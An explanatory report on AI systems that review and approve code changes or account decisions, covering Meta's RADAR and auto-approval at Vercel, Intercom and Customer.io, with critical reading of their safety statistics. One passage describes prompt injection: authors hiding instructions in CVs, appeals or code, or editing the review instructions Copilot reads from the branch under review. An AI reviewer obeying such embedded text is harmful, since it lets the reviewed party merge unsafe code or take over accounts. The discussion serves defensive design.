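# Automated AI reviewers with write authority over what they review

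## What an AI reviewer is, and what changes when it can act

An AI reviewer is a model that judges something against a standard. It might review a code change, a post, an account, or a command that an AI agent (a model that works through a task by running programs) is about to run. In software, until recently, a person read the verdict and decided what to do. Companies now act on some verdicts automatically, adding a code change to the product or closing an account because a model judged that they should. Write authority is the power to change the thing reviewed, by merging, deploying, running, banning or restoring it, without a further decision by a person.

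### One code change, from proposal to release

A programmer, or now often a coding agent, works on a separate copy of the code called a branch. When the work is ready, its author opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. (Meta calls it a diff, and GitLab, a code-hosting service, calls it a merge request.) Colleagues read the changed lines, comment on them, and approve the change or ask for another attempt. Meanwhile, an automated pipeline runs the company's tests. This pipeline, called CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), also builds and releases code. Once the reviews and tests are done, somebody merges the pull request, which adds the change to the shared code. Meta calls this landing. The pipeline then builds the new version and releases it, sometimes within minutes.

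If a merged change turns out to be faulty, the team can revert (undo) it. The revert rate is the share of merged changes that a team later reverts. Companies cite it as a measure of quality, but it omits faults that programmers repair with a further change and faults that nobody has found yet.

Branch protection stops programmers from merging code without review. It is a group of settings on a repository (the store that holds a project's code and its history) that block a merge until certain conditions are met. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the usual conditions on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service. An administrator can require a given number of approvals from people with write permission, and passing results from named tests. An optional setting cancels existing approvals when the author adds new code, so that an author can't get approval for something harmless and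 then add something else. Conditions can also vary by file. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of a company that wants two reviews from its security team on any change to its login code.

How well these protections work depends on who holds which permissions. By default, they do not apply to administrators. Any person or program with write permission can also set the result of a required test, unless an administrator has named the one app whose result counts.

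A program gets its permissions through an access token, a secret string that it presents in place of a password and that carries a list of permitted actions. A program whose token permits only reading code and posting comments cannot merge anything. But tokens often permit more than the job requires. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the guide to a service in which several Claude models examine a pull request, explains that the reviewer needs to read the code and to write comments and test results. During installation, the customer grants a wider set of permissions, which Anthropic's other features share. Anyone who steals a token can do whatever it permits, regardless of the reviewer's instructions.

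### One reported account, from flag to appeal

A review starts when another user reports an account or an automated filter flags it. A moderator or a model then compares the account's posts and behaviour with the platform's rules and leaves it alone, restricts it or closes it. Other cases are about who owns an account. A person says they have lost access, and the reviewer has to decide whether to hand the account over to them. An owner who disagrees with a decision can appeal to a person or another model for a second review, and a successful appeal restores the account.

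In software, people examine a pull request before merging it, and the change doesn't affect users until the merge. An account is often closed first, and the decision is reviewed afterwards only if the owner asks for a review and gets one.

### Four levels of authority

A reviewer can make a false approval, letting a bad item through, or a false rejection, blocking or removing an acceptable one. How much either mistake matters depends on the reviewer's authority, which can usefully be divided into four levels.

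At the first level, the reviewer comments. Anthropic's service posts its findings beside the relevant lines, grades them by severity, and always reports a neutral result, which GitHub's branch protection accepts for merging. A wrong comment wastes a few minutes of the reader's time. If the service misses a bug, the human reviewer is in roughly the same position as without it, unless they reviewed less carefully because a model had already checked the code.

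At the second level the reviewer can block a change. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet infrastructure company's system, in which up to seven specialised models check a merge request for issues such as security and performance. A coordinating model discards duplicates and weak findings, then decides whether to approve the change. Any critical finding blocks the merge, but Cloudflare designed the system to favour approval, so it approves a change with a single warning. A human reviewer can override a block with a two-word comment. In the 30 days to 9 April 2026 the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests, and engineers used the override 288 times, or on 0.6% of merge requests.

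Cloudflare is proud of the 0.6% figure, which does suggest that the blocks were tolerable, but it doesn't measure the rate of false rejections. An engineer who thinks a finding is mistaken may find it quicker to change the line than to invoke an emergency override, and the figure wouldn't count that case. It also doesn't count false approvals, since they give nobody a reason to override anything.

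At the third level, the reviewer's approval satisfies the requirement for a second party. In 2025, GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* described the pull request as a gate that needed another developer's approval, and promised in its title that developers would "always own the merge button". On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that Copilot, the company's AI assistant, could submit an approval that counts towards the required number. The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and new code cancels Copilot's approval as it would a colleague's. A developer may still press the merge button, so the 2025 promise is still literally true. But on a branch that requires one approval, that developer can now be the author of the change, with no other person involved.

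At the fourth level, the reviewer carries out the action itself. Examples include Meta's RADAR, which merges some code changes that no human reviewer has approved, and any moderation system that closes accounts on a model's verdict alone. A team can get nearly the same result by combining ordinary settings. GitHub lets users set a pull request to merge automatically once it meets every requirement. If the only requirement left is an approval and Copilot is allowed to give it, Copilot's approval triggers the merge, and the last human decision came before the review.

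The level therefore depends on how the reviewer is configured, not on the model. GitHub's Copilot leaves a plain comment unless an administrator configures it to approve, so the same product can be at level one in one repository and level three in another. Anthropic explains how customers can use its severity counts in their own pipeline to block a merge if the reviewer finds any serious bugs, which turns a level-one reviewer into a level-two reviewer with a few lines of code.

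Each increase in an AI reviewer's authority changes which of its mistakes do harm. Once the reviewer can block work, a false rejection does harm by stopping that work. When its approval counts toward acceptance, a false approval removes a check that would otherwise have happened. When the reviewer acts by itself, both kinds of mistake take effect immediately, and people can only repair them afterwards.

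### Why the two mistakes cost different amounts

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 items, of which 900 are acceptable and 100 are bad, and misjudges one in ten of each. It will make 10 false approvals and 90 false rejections. The table below shows how many hours of people's time those mistakes take up, first for merging code and then for closing reported accounts, where a false approval means a bad account stays open. The hours are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

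| | Merging code | Closing accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false approvals | Nine small faults at 10 hours each and one outage at 1,000 hours: 1,090 hours | Ten spam accounts that last until the next report, at 10 hours each: 100 hours |
| 90 false rejections | Authors explain or rework the change, at 1 hour each: 90 hours | Owners appeal and lose work or customers, at 20 hours each: 1,800 hours |
| Total | 1,180 hours | 1,900 hours |

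If the model is made stricter, so that false approvals halve and false rejections double, the time lost to errors falls to 725 hours for merging code but rises to 3,650 hours for closing accounts. An accuracy figure alone, 90% in this case, doesn't show that the same adjustment helps in one setting and does harm in the other.

The pattern has exceptions. A false rejection does great harm when it blocks a repair during an outage, which is why Cloudflare built its override. A criminal who uses an account to defraud people can do far more than ten hours' damage while it stays open. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a stranger's claim to own an account, that false approval locks out the owner and gives the thief control.

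Cloudflare says its system does not replace human review, which helps explain why it tilts towards approval, even though the table makes that tilt look odd for a system that reviews code. If a colleague will also check the code, a false approval by the model does little harm, and needless blocks are the main nuisance. Without that second review, the same tilt becomes dangerous. A company that raises its reviewer from level two to level three therefore has to reconsider the settings that worked well before.

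People also discover the two mistakes in different ways. Owners of wrongly closed accounts complain, at least when they can find a way to. Nobody appeals a false approval, so a wrongly approved code change goes unnoticed until something breaks.

### The rule of two parties

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may both make and approve a sensitive change. It comes from accounting, where the standard example is a cheque that needs two signatures. The Journal of Accountancy's *Lessons in internal control lapses from major fraud cases* describes a case without this separation, in which a US State Department employee could create, approve and sign cheques, and embezzled more than $650,000.

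The rule entered computer security as payments and records moved onto computers, and researchers in the 1980s worked out how software could enforce it. One refinement from that work applies the rule to each transaction, whatever the person's job title. A clerk may both prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but may not issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. GitHub applies the rule in this form to Copilot's coding agent. Where a repository requires approvals, someone who asks the agent to write a change can approve the resulting pull request, but their approval does not count towards the requirement, which in effect treats them as one of the makers.

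The rule guards against both error and fraud, and the second party needs a different quality for each. To guard against error, it has to make different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss one bad change in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one bad change in a hundred. If they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing and one in ten still gets through. Errors are correlated when two reviewers make mistakes on the same items more often than chance would produce. Cloudflare's seven specialists look for different things, which helps. But Cloudflare also lists weaknesses its AI reviewers share, including not knowing why a system is designed the way it is and trouble with bugs that depend on exact timing. An eighth model with those weaknesses would do little to catch such bugs.

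A reviewer can miss a mistake that it is capable of catching. One way this happens is rubber-stamping, which means approving something without an examination that could have led to refusal. In a rubber-stamp cascade, each approver relies on an earlier approval, so one error passes every stage while the record shows several approvals.

Review by a second party guards against fraud only if the first party cannot control the second. AI reviewers are vulnerable to such control through prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the reviewed material as an instruction. A language model receives its instructions and the material as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between them, so someone who submits a code change or an appeal can try to instruct the reviewer.

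In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that the screening model passes it. David C argues that developers may never fully fix prompt injection and should instead limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds. The post endorses the principle that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party supplied the text it is reading. An AI reviewer with write authority can hardly follow this principle, because its purpose is to read text from people who aren't allowed to merge the change or restore the account, and then to do it for them. The remaining option is to keep its powers narrow, for instance by restricting which files it may approve.

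Sometimes the author also has a legitimate way to instruct the reviewer. GitHub notes that Copilot reads a repository's review instructions from the branch under review, so that teams can try out new instructions before merging them. A pull request's author can therefore change the instructions Copilot will use to review it. This is convenient while Copilot only comments, but once its approval counts, an administrator has good reason to bar it from approving changes to those instruction files.

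### Why companies are removing the human step

AI writes code faster than people can review it. Salesforce's *Scaling code reviews* reports that AI helped the company's engineers write code faster, but pull requests took longer to get through as senior staff switched all day between large AI-assisted changes. Cloudflare also says that review reliably delays teams. Both companies built AI review systems and have some interest in making the delays sound bad, but simple arithmetic shows the same problem. If ten people can each review five changes a day, and coding agents raise the team's output from 40 changes a day to 100, either the backlog grows by 50 every day or each change gets half the attention.

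Reviewers begin to rubber-stamp changes when they give them only half their attention. The companies' best argument is therefore that an AI reviewer may be more fairly compared with a hurried colleague at the end of a long queue than with the careful one the two-party rule assumes. Developers GitHub interviewed in 2025 said they examined AI-written changes as closely as anyone else's, though this is self-reported. Salesforce and Meta have responded differently to growing code volume. Salesforce says it designed its system to stretch human judgement further, while Meta no longer requires a human reviewer for some changes.

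## Meta's RADAR: code changes that merge without a human reviewer

RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, is Meta's system for merging low-risk code changes without waiting for a colleague to read them. Meta's engineers described it in a May 2026 paper, by which time it had merged more than 331,000 changes.

Meta built RADAR because there was too much code to review. In a year, the number of changes each developer produced per month rose by 51%, and the average change that a person merged roughly doubled in length (up 105.9%). Together, these increases mean about three times as much code per developer. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period. SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026) reports 220% growth in code changes to the company's internal platforms, summarising a Reuters investigation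 based partly on internal Meta documents.

### How the Diff Risk Score ranks changes

RADAR relies heavily on the Diff Risk Score to decide which changes can skip human review. The score is a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta calls these incidents SEVs, and they are faults serious enough to affect users, for instance by breaking a core feature or exposing private data. Meta developed the score before RADAR to loosen its code freezes, periods around events such as Black Friday when it restricted merging because usage was high and few engineers were available to fix faults.

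The version Meta used during 2023 was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, with about a dozen inputs, such as the number of files in the change and whether an earlier change to the same file had caused an incident. The formula couldn't read the code, so it could flag a change that only added comments to a file with a past incident. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested language models in its place. The best one had already trained on Meta's past code changes, and the team trained it further on changes labeled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they hadn't. The model predicts this label from a new change's title, test plan and code, and the probability it assigns to a 1 is the risk score.

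Incidents are so rare that the team rebalanced the training data to one incident-causing change for every five harmless ones. The raw score is therefore a poor estimate of the true probability of an incident, but it can still rank changes, and RADAR's limits are based on rank. A limit of P20 admits the 20% of changes with the lowest scores, and P50 admits the lowest-scoring half.

Abreu and colleagues tested the risk model on 181,052 changes it had not seen, of which 305 had caused incidents. The tenth of changes that the model scored as riskiest contained 42.3% of the incident-causing changes, and the riskiest half contained 88.5%. The other 11.5%, about 35 changes, were in the half scored as safer.

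Meta's early experience with risk scores was encouraging. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports that during the winter 2023 freeze, the company held back only 16% of changes. Engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous year, and outages fell by 52%. Meta (2025) adds that during a major partner event in 2024, its engineers merged over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with "minimal production impact". These are comparisons with other years or with no merging at all, so they are weak evidence that the risk scores caused the improvements. Meta was also using the score to decide which changes had to wait during a freeze, and its normal peer review still applied to the rest, whereas RADAR uses the score to decide which changes need no peer review.

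*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers often regard the score as a black box because it marks a change as dangerous with little explanation. This gives them a reason to question a high score that blocks a change, but not a low score that lets it through.

### Four routes to a merge

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some come from people, some from codemods, which are programs that make the same kind of edit throughout a codebase, and the rest from RACER, an AI agent that looks for cleanup work, such as removing unused code or simplifying an overcomplicated function. RACER follows runbooks, which are structured prompts that each cover one kind of task.

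| Author | Who or what vouches for the author | Risk score limit | AI reviewer | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule codemod | People approve the codemod once | None | None | None for individual changes |
| AI codemod | People vet its configuration | Typically P20 | Reads every change | Only if a check fails |
| RACER runbook | People vet the runbook, and it needs a 60-day safety record | P50 for trusted runbooks, P20 for others | Reads every change | Only if a check fails |
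| Person | Job, length of service and an on-call team | P5 by default | Reads every change | After the merge, or never |

The table's limits for AI authors apply in one part of Meta and its partner teams. Other parts set their own limits, which are usually stricter. The engineers also write that the first part has relaxed its limit for bots so much that it effectively bypasses the score and relies directly on the AI reviewer. That is hard to reconcile with a limit of P50. If the statement is right, RADAR has one check fewer there than the general description suggests.

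A change from an AI codemod or a runbook has to pass three checks before RADAR will merge it. The first rules out open-source code, anything that needs additional reviews, and code in scope for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on companies' financial controls. The change must also come from a source that Meta has admitted to the system based on a record of safe merges and few reverts. The second check is the risk score.

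The third is the AI reviewer, a language model that reads the code and looks for signs of safety or risk. Signs of safety include removing dead code, adding logging and updating tests. If a change alters what the program does, the model judges whether it is correct and safe enough to skip human review. The model's confidence must be at least 8 out of 10 for every part of the change, and a single sign of risk sends the whole change to a person. A confidence of 8 out of 10 does not necessarily mean that the model is right 80% of the time, so sending any change with a sign of risk to a person is probably a more dependable safeguard than the confidence threshold.

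Meta also caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day to limit the damage from a flawed prompt. Changes from bots merge only after a delay, during which a person can reject them, though nobody is required to look at them.

RACER's history shows how much human attention this replaces. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) studied the agent when people still reviewed all its changes and faced what the team called a "wall of diffs". A RACER change that engineers merged without edits took only about 4% of the effort of an ordinary change. Either such changes were easy to check or people barely checked them, so either way removing the human reviewer loses little. But engineers edited 65% of RACER's successful changes before merging them. Some of those edits were probably trivial, and Meta now admits only runbooks with a good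 record, but it would still help to know what people were fixing.

RADAR has two stages for changes made by people. The first checks the author, the change and the test results. The author must be in an engineering or data role, or have made more than ten changes in the past year, and must belong to a team with someone on call. Software engineering interns must have been at the company for at least 60 days. RADAR also excludes changes that touch blocked files or contain blocked phrases. It then applies the AI reviewer and the risk score, normally admitting only the safest 5%. If the change passes, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it later. If the change also meets the second stage's stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review.

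The author of an eligible change can always choose to wait for a colleague to review it instead. This option is sensible for cautious engineers, but it also lets the author decide whether another person checks the change.

### The safety figures and the group behind them

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them (62%), with a peak of 25,000 reviews a day. Meta's engineers report that changes that went through RADAR had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of changes that did not.

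RADAR takes the lowest-risk changes by design, so the second figure compares two groups of changes that differed before review. *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a blog post about coding tools, restates the figure as one fiftieth of the rate for "human-reviewed code", which wrongly suggests that the AI reviewer is fifty times better than a human one.

A hypothetical example from Meta's engineers shows how large this effect can be. In it, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At the rate Liu and colleagues give, about two in a thousand, 100,000 changes would include 200 that cause incidents. The flagged group would have 10,000 changes and 120 incidents, a rate of 1.2%. The other 90,000 changes would have 80 incidents, a rate of 0.089%. The flagged group would therefore be 13.5 times as incident-prone as the rest before any review. A reviewer who got only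 the unflagged changes and approved them all unread could report an incident rate less than a thirteenth of everyone else's.

The measured figures from 2023 show a smaller but still large gap. If the riskier half of changes contains 88.5% of the incident-causing ones and the safer half 11.5%, changes in the riskier half are 7.7 times as likely to cause an incident. If RADAR only selected the safer half and did nothing else, it would look nearly eight times as safe as human review.

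That leaves a further factor of six or seven between 7.7 and 50. The AI reviewer may account for some of it by catching real faults, but RADAR also has other ways of selecting low-risk changes. It applies stricter limits than P50 to many changes, avoids sensitive files, prefers authors with good records, and favours kinds of change that rarely break anything, such as deleting unused code. Meta's published totals don't separate these effects, so they don't show how much the AI reviewer contributes.

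Incidents differ by a factor of fifty and reverts by only a factor of three, which also suggests that selection may explain much of the result. Meta trained the score to predict incidents, not reverts, so selection should produce a larger difference in incidents. The gap could have other causes, such as engineers reverting many harmless changes as a precaution. Even so, the one-third figure for reverts is probably less flattering and more useful than the incident figure.

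The published revert and incident rates may also be too low for the changes RADAR merged, because Meta calculates them over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 it didn't merge. Human reviewers presumably handled some of those, and authors may have abandoned others, which then couldn't cause incidents. In the worst case, all the reverts and incidents came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged, and the rates for those changes would be 1.6 times the published ones. They would then have a little over half the revert rate of other changes and about 1/31 of the incident rate.

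The number of incidents behind the ratio must be small. If other changes cause incidents at roughly the rates in Meta's earlier papers, one fiftieth of that rate is one incident per 25,000 to 30,000 changes, or 10 to 20 incidents in total. With so few, a true ratio of 1/30 could appear as 1/50 by luck alone. The engineers' statistical test rules out luck as the cause of the whole difference, but it doesn't show whether the groups were comparable to begin with.

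Ten or twenty incidents in half a million changes is a low number, however Meta chose the changes, and none of this means RADAR is unsafe. A company deciding whether to skip review for such changes may care more about that number than about the ratio, but it needs to know how many of the incidents a human reviewer would have prevented.

Meta's engineers address this in a footnote. They say that experts examined every incident, and the awkward wording seems to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is their best reply because it considers the same changes with and without human review. But it depends on Meta's own experts judging a Meta system in hindsight. A reviewer might also prevent an incident without noticing its cause, by asking for another test or a slower release.

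A randomised trial would be more convincing. Meta could send a random half of the changes that passed all of RADAR's checks to human reviewers as well. It has run similar trials on high-risk changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues studied over 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5%. They assigned an additional reviewer to a random group, and warned code authors in that group who tried to merge without approval from a recommended reviewer. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while time spent reviewing rose by only 0.45%.

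A trial of RADAR would have trouble measuring incidents because they are so rare. At a rate of one per 25,000 to 30,000 changes, a trial with 100,000 changes in each group would produce only three or four incidents per group. Reverts would be more practical to measure, as would the number of changes that human reviewers rejected after RADAR had approved them. Vercel, a web-hosting company, did test its own version before adopting it, and Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports no reverts among 671 low-risk changes that skipped review.

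### Relaxing the limit from P25 to P50

Meta later relaxed the risk-score limit to admit the safest half of changes instead of the safest quarter. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and 26.31% of human-written changes passed the first stage. The engineers conclude that the new limit let more changes through without making the system less safe, and suggest that other companies could start with a strict limit and relax it gradually.

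That's reasonable advice, but these figures do little to support it. The engineers report no approval rate from before the new limit, so the size of the increase is unknown. For safety, they repeat the ratios of one third and one fiftieth, which cover all 535,290 changes from both periods, and combining the periods could obscure a rise in incidents after the new limit. Separate figures for each period would be better evidence, and figures for changes between P25 and P50 would be better still, since only those became eligible under the new limit. The engineers acknowledge that Meta also kept updating its models and admitting new sources, so even a before-and-after comparison would reflect several causes.

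### How much time RADAR saves

The engineers also report a reduction of over 330% in the median time from publishing a change to closing it. This can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The DX newsletter article *what are code reviews even for* takes it to mean that changes closed 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70%. If the engineers meant that other changes took 330% longer, the reduction would be about 77%. The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%.

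A large time saving is plausible, since a change that needs no human reviewer doesn't have to wait for one. But selection also affects this comparison, because small, routine changes would probably close sooner than others under any system. The engineers describe their method as similar to difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time and so allows for fixed differences between them. But they don't give the full model, and they note that the method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

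### What the engineers concede

Meta's engineers say the safety comparison is not a causal estimate and that changes were not randomly assigned to RADAR. They warn that incident rates, like revert rates, miss some harm, and that it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused an incident. They expect the results to depend on Meta's testing and release systems, which other companies may lack.

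Meta also withholds the underlying data and exact dates, citing privacy and confidentiality, so no outsider can redo the comparison. The people who evaluated RADAR work for Meta. They may well have done the analysis honestly, but they chose the measures, the comparison group and the period, and changing any of these could have produced a less impressive ratio.

Colleagues who review each other's code learn how it works, so someone else can repair it if the author is away or leaves. The engineers concede that merging without review saves reviewers' time but reduces this familiarity. They examined the network of people who learn from each other's reviews and judged the time saved to be worth the loss so far, because RADAR handles different kinds of changes from the ones people usually review. They add that this may stop being true as RADAR expands.

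This defence is fair, but it weakens the headline result. If RADAR's changes are so different from others that nobody loses much by not reading them, a simple comparison of incident rates isn't valid either. Those rates also wouldn't reflect the loss of knowledge for some time. A team could go months without reading its bots' changes and discover that nobody understood the code only when a change failed.

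### Later developments

Meta has continued to add automated checks since May. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's use of language models to write tests that try to expose bugs in a change before it merges. Such tests would be most valuable for code that nobody reads. A model that writes tests may share blind spots with a model that reviews code, but unlike an AI reviewer's opinion, a failing test can demonstrate a fault by running the program.

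PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library that began at Meta, announced in its May 2026 plan for AI coding that it would build its own version of RADAR. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported in November that this version, called GreenLight, lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers.

PyTorch (2026) describes RADAR as "predicated on trust of the author". RADAR's human authors are Meta staff whose identity and record the company knows, but anyone on the internet can propose a change to PyTorch. PyTorch therefore planned to limit automatic approval, in which the AI reviewer replaces the second person, to maintainers who could already approve other people's changes to the same files. PyTorch (2026) gives the aim as speeding up changes that are already easy to review, without lowering the standard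 for merging.

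## Vercel, Intercom and Customer.io: AI approval in place of a colleague's

Companies much smaller than Meta also let a model's approval replace a colleague's, and three have published results: Vercel, which hosts websites; Intercom (since renamed Fin), which makes customer-support software; and Customer.io, whose software sends marketing messages for other businesses. They mostly work at the third level of authority, where the AI reviewer approves a change and the change's author merges it. All three leave harder changes to people, so their results, like RADAR's, describe the easier cases.

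### Sorting by risk at Vercel

Vercel ran its trial on one repository, which holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. The repository receives over 400 pull requests a week, and each one used to need a person's approval. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that the average pull request took 29 hours to merge after its author marked it ready.

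Vercel now uses a classifier, built on Google's Gemini model, to decide which pull requests need a person's approval. It reads the title, description and changed lines, and labels the pull request high or low risk. A person must still approve high-risk changes, which affect logins, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity. The system automatically approves low-risk changes, which include styling, tests, documentation and features that users can't see yet. The model has to quote lines from the change and explain its reasoning before labeling it, so that it bases the label on the code rather than the title.

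Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and a person must always approve changes to files that the repository's ownership list assigns to particular reviewers.

The classifier identifies the type of change but doesn't check whether the change works. A change that accidentally hides the sign-up button can still be classified as styling. Phamous and colleagues argue that most changes to a mature product need only verification that they work, and that AI does this well. But in the design they describe, no model verifies low-risk changes, which leaves verification to the automated tests and the change's author. Vercel is in effect assuming that these changes don't need a reviewer.

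The team introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the classifier labelled every pull request but the labels had no effect, and the team spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt. In the second, the labels and the reasons for them appeared as comments, with a link for reporting mistakes. In the third, a low-risk label counted as an approval. The team decided beforehand to stop if the revert rate passed 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if rollbacks to an earlier version of the site passed 7.2 a week, or if engineers turned against the system.

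Setting limits in advance is good practice because people easily excuse a bad result once they have it. But the revert limit was loose. Low-risk changes that people reviewed had a revert rate of 0.39%, and the rate for unreviewed ones could have risen to 13 times that without ending the trial.

The team also tuned the classifier to flag too many changes rather than miss risky ones. It labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, but only 0.2% of styling changes. The remaining 8% or so of security changes can be approved automatically unless the ownership list requires a review. Some of these may be harmless, such as a clearer error message on a login page. Vercel gives only percentages, so the number of security changes that skipped review is unknown.

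The link for reporting mistakes is unlikely to help much with that 8%. Engineers have less reason to report a risky change labelled low-risk, which they can merge straight away, than a harmless one labelled high-risk, which has to wait for a colleague. Vercel adds confirmed mistakes to the examples it tests the classifier on, so if most of them are cases where the classifier was too cautious, it could gradually become more lenient.

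### Reading the code at Intercom and Customer.io

Intercom's AI reviewer, nicknamed Shrek, does more of a colleague's job. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a group of sub-agents, each with one question to answer. One checks whether the author has explained the problem, and another whether the code matches the explanation. Others look for logical errors, safety concerns, departures from the company's usual practices and effects on code elsewhere. In a test on old pull requests, the system flagged a one-line change to some on-screen text. The engineers assumed the system was wrong, then found that the new text contradicted a validation rule in another part of the product.

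The reviewer uses both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Claude writes most of Intercom's code, so it is sensible to add another company's model because it may make different mistakes than Claude.

Fin engineers said in a May 2026 webinar that Shrek also would not approve a change of more than 150 lines in their main repository, whatever the sub-agents concluded. Fin's *2×*, published in April, reports that 86% of the changes Shrek approved had 20 lines or fewer. At that point, Shrek evaluated roughly 60% of pull requests, and 19.2% of all merged pull requests had no human reviewer. Fin wanted to raise that share above 50% by the end of the month.

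That target looks hard to reach under the company's own standards. In May, the safety sub-agent passed only 36% of pull requests in the main repository. Even if those all passed the other checks, the approval rate there could not exceed 36% unless the company relaxed its safety criteria or engineers submitted different kinds of change. In DX's *Doubling the productivity of your engineering team using AI*, Brian Scanlan, a senior engineer, predicts that engineers will shape their work to qualify for automatic approval. This should produce smaller changes that are easier to undo, but an engineer in a hurry could also split a risky change into several pieces that each look harmless.

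Customer.io's reviewer treats size as one of several signs of complexity. Bates explains in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the reviewer first estimates complexity from the number of lines, files and components in a change. It raises the estimate if the change touches a sensitive area, such as permissions. It then considers tests, monitoring and plans for undoing the change, which can justify more confidence but can't make a complex change count as simple. Architectural changes always go to a person.

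In one example Bates gives, a developer's code needed to send an outside service a user's ID and some details of their activity, but the record it sent also contained the user's name and email address. The code passed its tests, but the AI reviewer traced the data to the outside service, identified the privacy problem and referred the change to a person.

Engineers disagree about whether the size of a change should matter. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, describes a similar reviewer at the backup company Rewind and calls size a misleading measure of risk. A twelve-line database change can lock a large table and take the product offline, while thousands of lines of automatically generated code may be harmless. This is a good objection to using size alone, but at Intercom a short change still has to satisfy the safety sub-agent, so the size limit only adds a reason to refuse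 approval.

### How much a clean record proves

Engineers reverted none of Vercel's 671 unreviewed low-risk changes, compared with 2 (0.39%) of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed anyway. Phamous and colleagues correctly conclude that skipping review "made no measurable difference", but the trial was too small to detect any but a large one.

If the unreviewed changes also had a true revert rate of 0.39%, the chance of seeing no reverts among 671 would be 0.9961^671, or about 7%. A clean record would take a little luck, but it wouldn't be very surprising. The 0.39% is also uncertain, since it rests on two reverts. If review made no difference and those two reverts had fallen at random among all 1,184 changes, both would have landed in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

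The result is therefore consistent with no difference between the reviewed and unreviewed groups, or with a small difference in either direction. Vercel puts the upper limit for the unreviewed group at 0.6%, about one and a half times the rate in the reviewed group.

Vercel calls the reviewed changes a control group, but it didn't assign changes to the groups at random. Authors could ask for a review even when one wasn't required, and they did so for 43% of low-risk changes. Some teams like reviewing each other's work. Other authors presumably asked because they were unsure of their code, which would make the reviewed group riskier and the unreviewed group look safer by comparison. A random trial would remove this bias, but it would need about 6,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate. Vercel's repository could supply that many in under a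 year.

The other companies' clean records are even weaker evidence. Dividing three by the number of changes gives a rough upper limit on the true failure rate, because a completely clean record would occur only about 5% of the time if the rate were that high.

| | Changes | Failures counted | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom's pilot | Just over 100 | No reverts | About 3% |
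| Customer.io | About 500 | No production incidents | About 0.6% |
| Vercel | 671 | No reverts | About 0.45% |

Vercel's 0.6% comes from a more cautious formula, but the difference doesn't matter much here.

Customer.io's record covers three months, during which the AI reviewer approved over 60% of all pull requests. An upper limit of 0.6% would allow three incidents in every 500 changes, and incidents are normally rarer than that. At Meta, about two changes in a thousand cause an incident. At that rate, 500 changes would pass without an incident 37% of the time. So although Customer.io selects safer changes for AI approval, it could have got the same clean record if those changes were as dangerous as Meta's average change. It would need about 1,500 clean changes to bring the upper limit down to Meta's rate.

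Vercel's headline figure also needs a correction or an explanation. Phamous and colleagues report that 58% of all pull requests merge without a human reviewer. But only 671 of the 1,184 low-risk pull requests did so, which is 57%, and since every high-risk one needs a human reviewer, the share of all pull requests must be lower. Either the 58% comes from a later period, when more authors skipped review, or it is the share of low-risk pull requests.

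### Intercom's tenfold difference in reverts

Intercom reports lower revert rates for AI-written code than for human-written code. The rates were 0.53% and 5.39% for the backend, which runs on the company's servers, and 0.22% and 2.00% for the frontend, which users see. Intercom presents these figures as evidence that its AI reviewer is at least as good as a human one, and North repeats the backend figures in arguing for AI approval.

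The figures compare changes by who wrote them and don't separate them by who reviewed them. Agents drove about 93% of Intercom's pull requests, while the AI reviewer approved about 19%. Even if all the changes it approved were AI-written, people must have approved about four-fifths of the AI-written changes, assuming the figures cover similar periods. The 0.53% therefore mostly describes AI-written code that passed human review.

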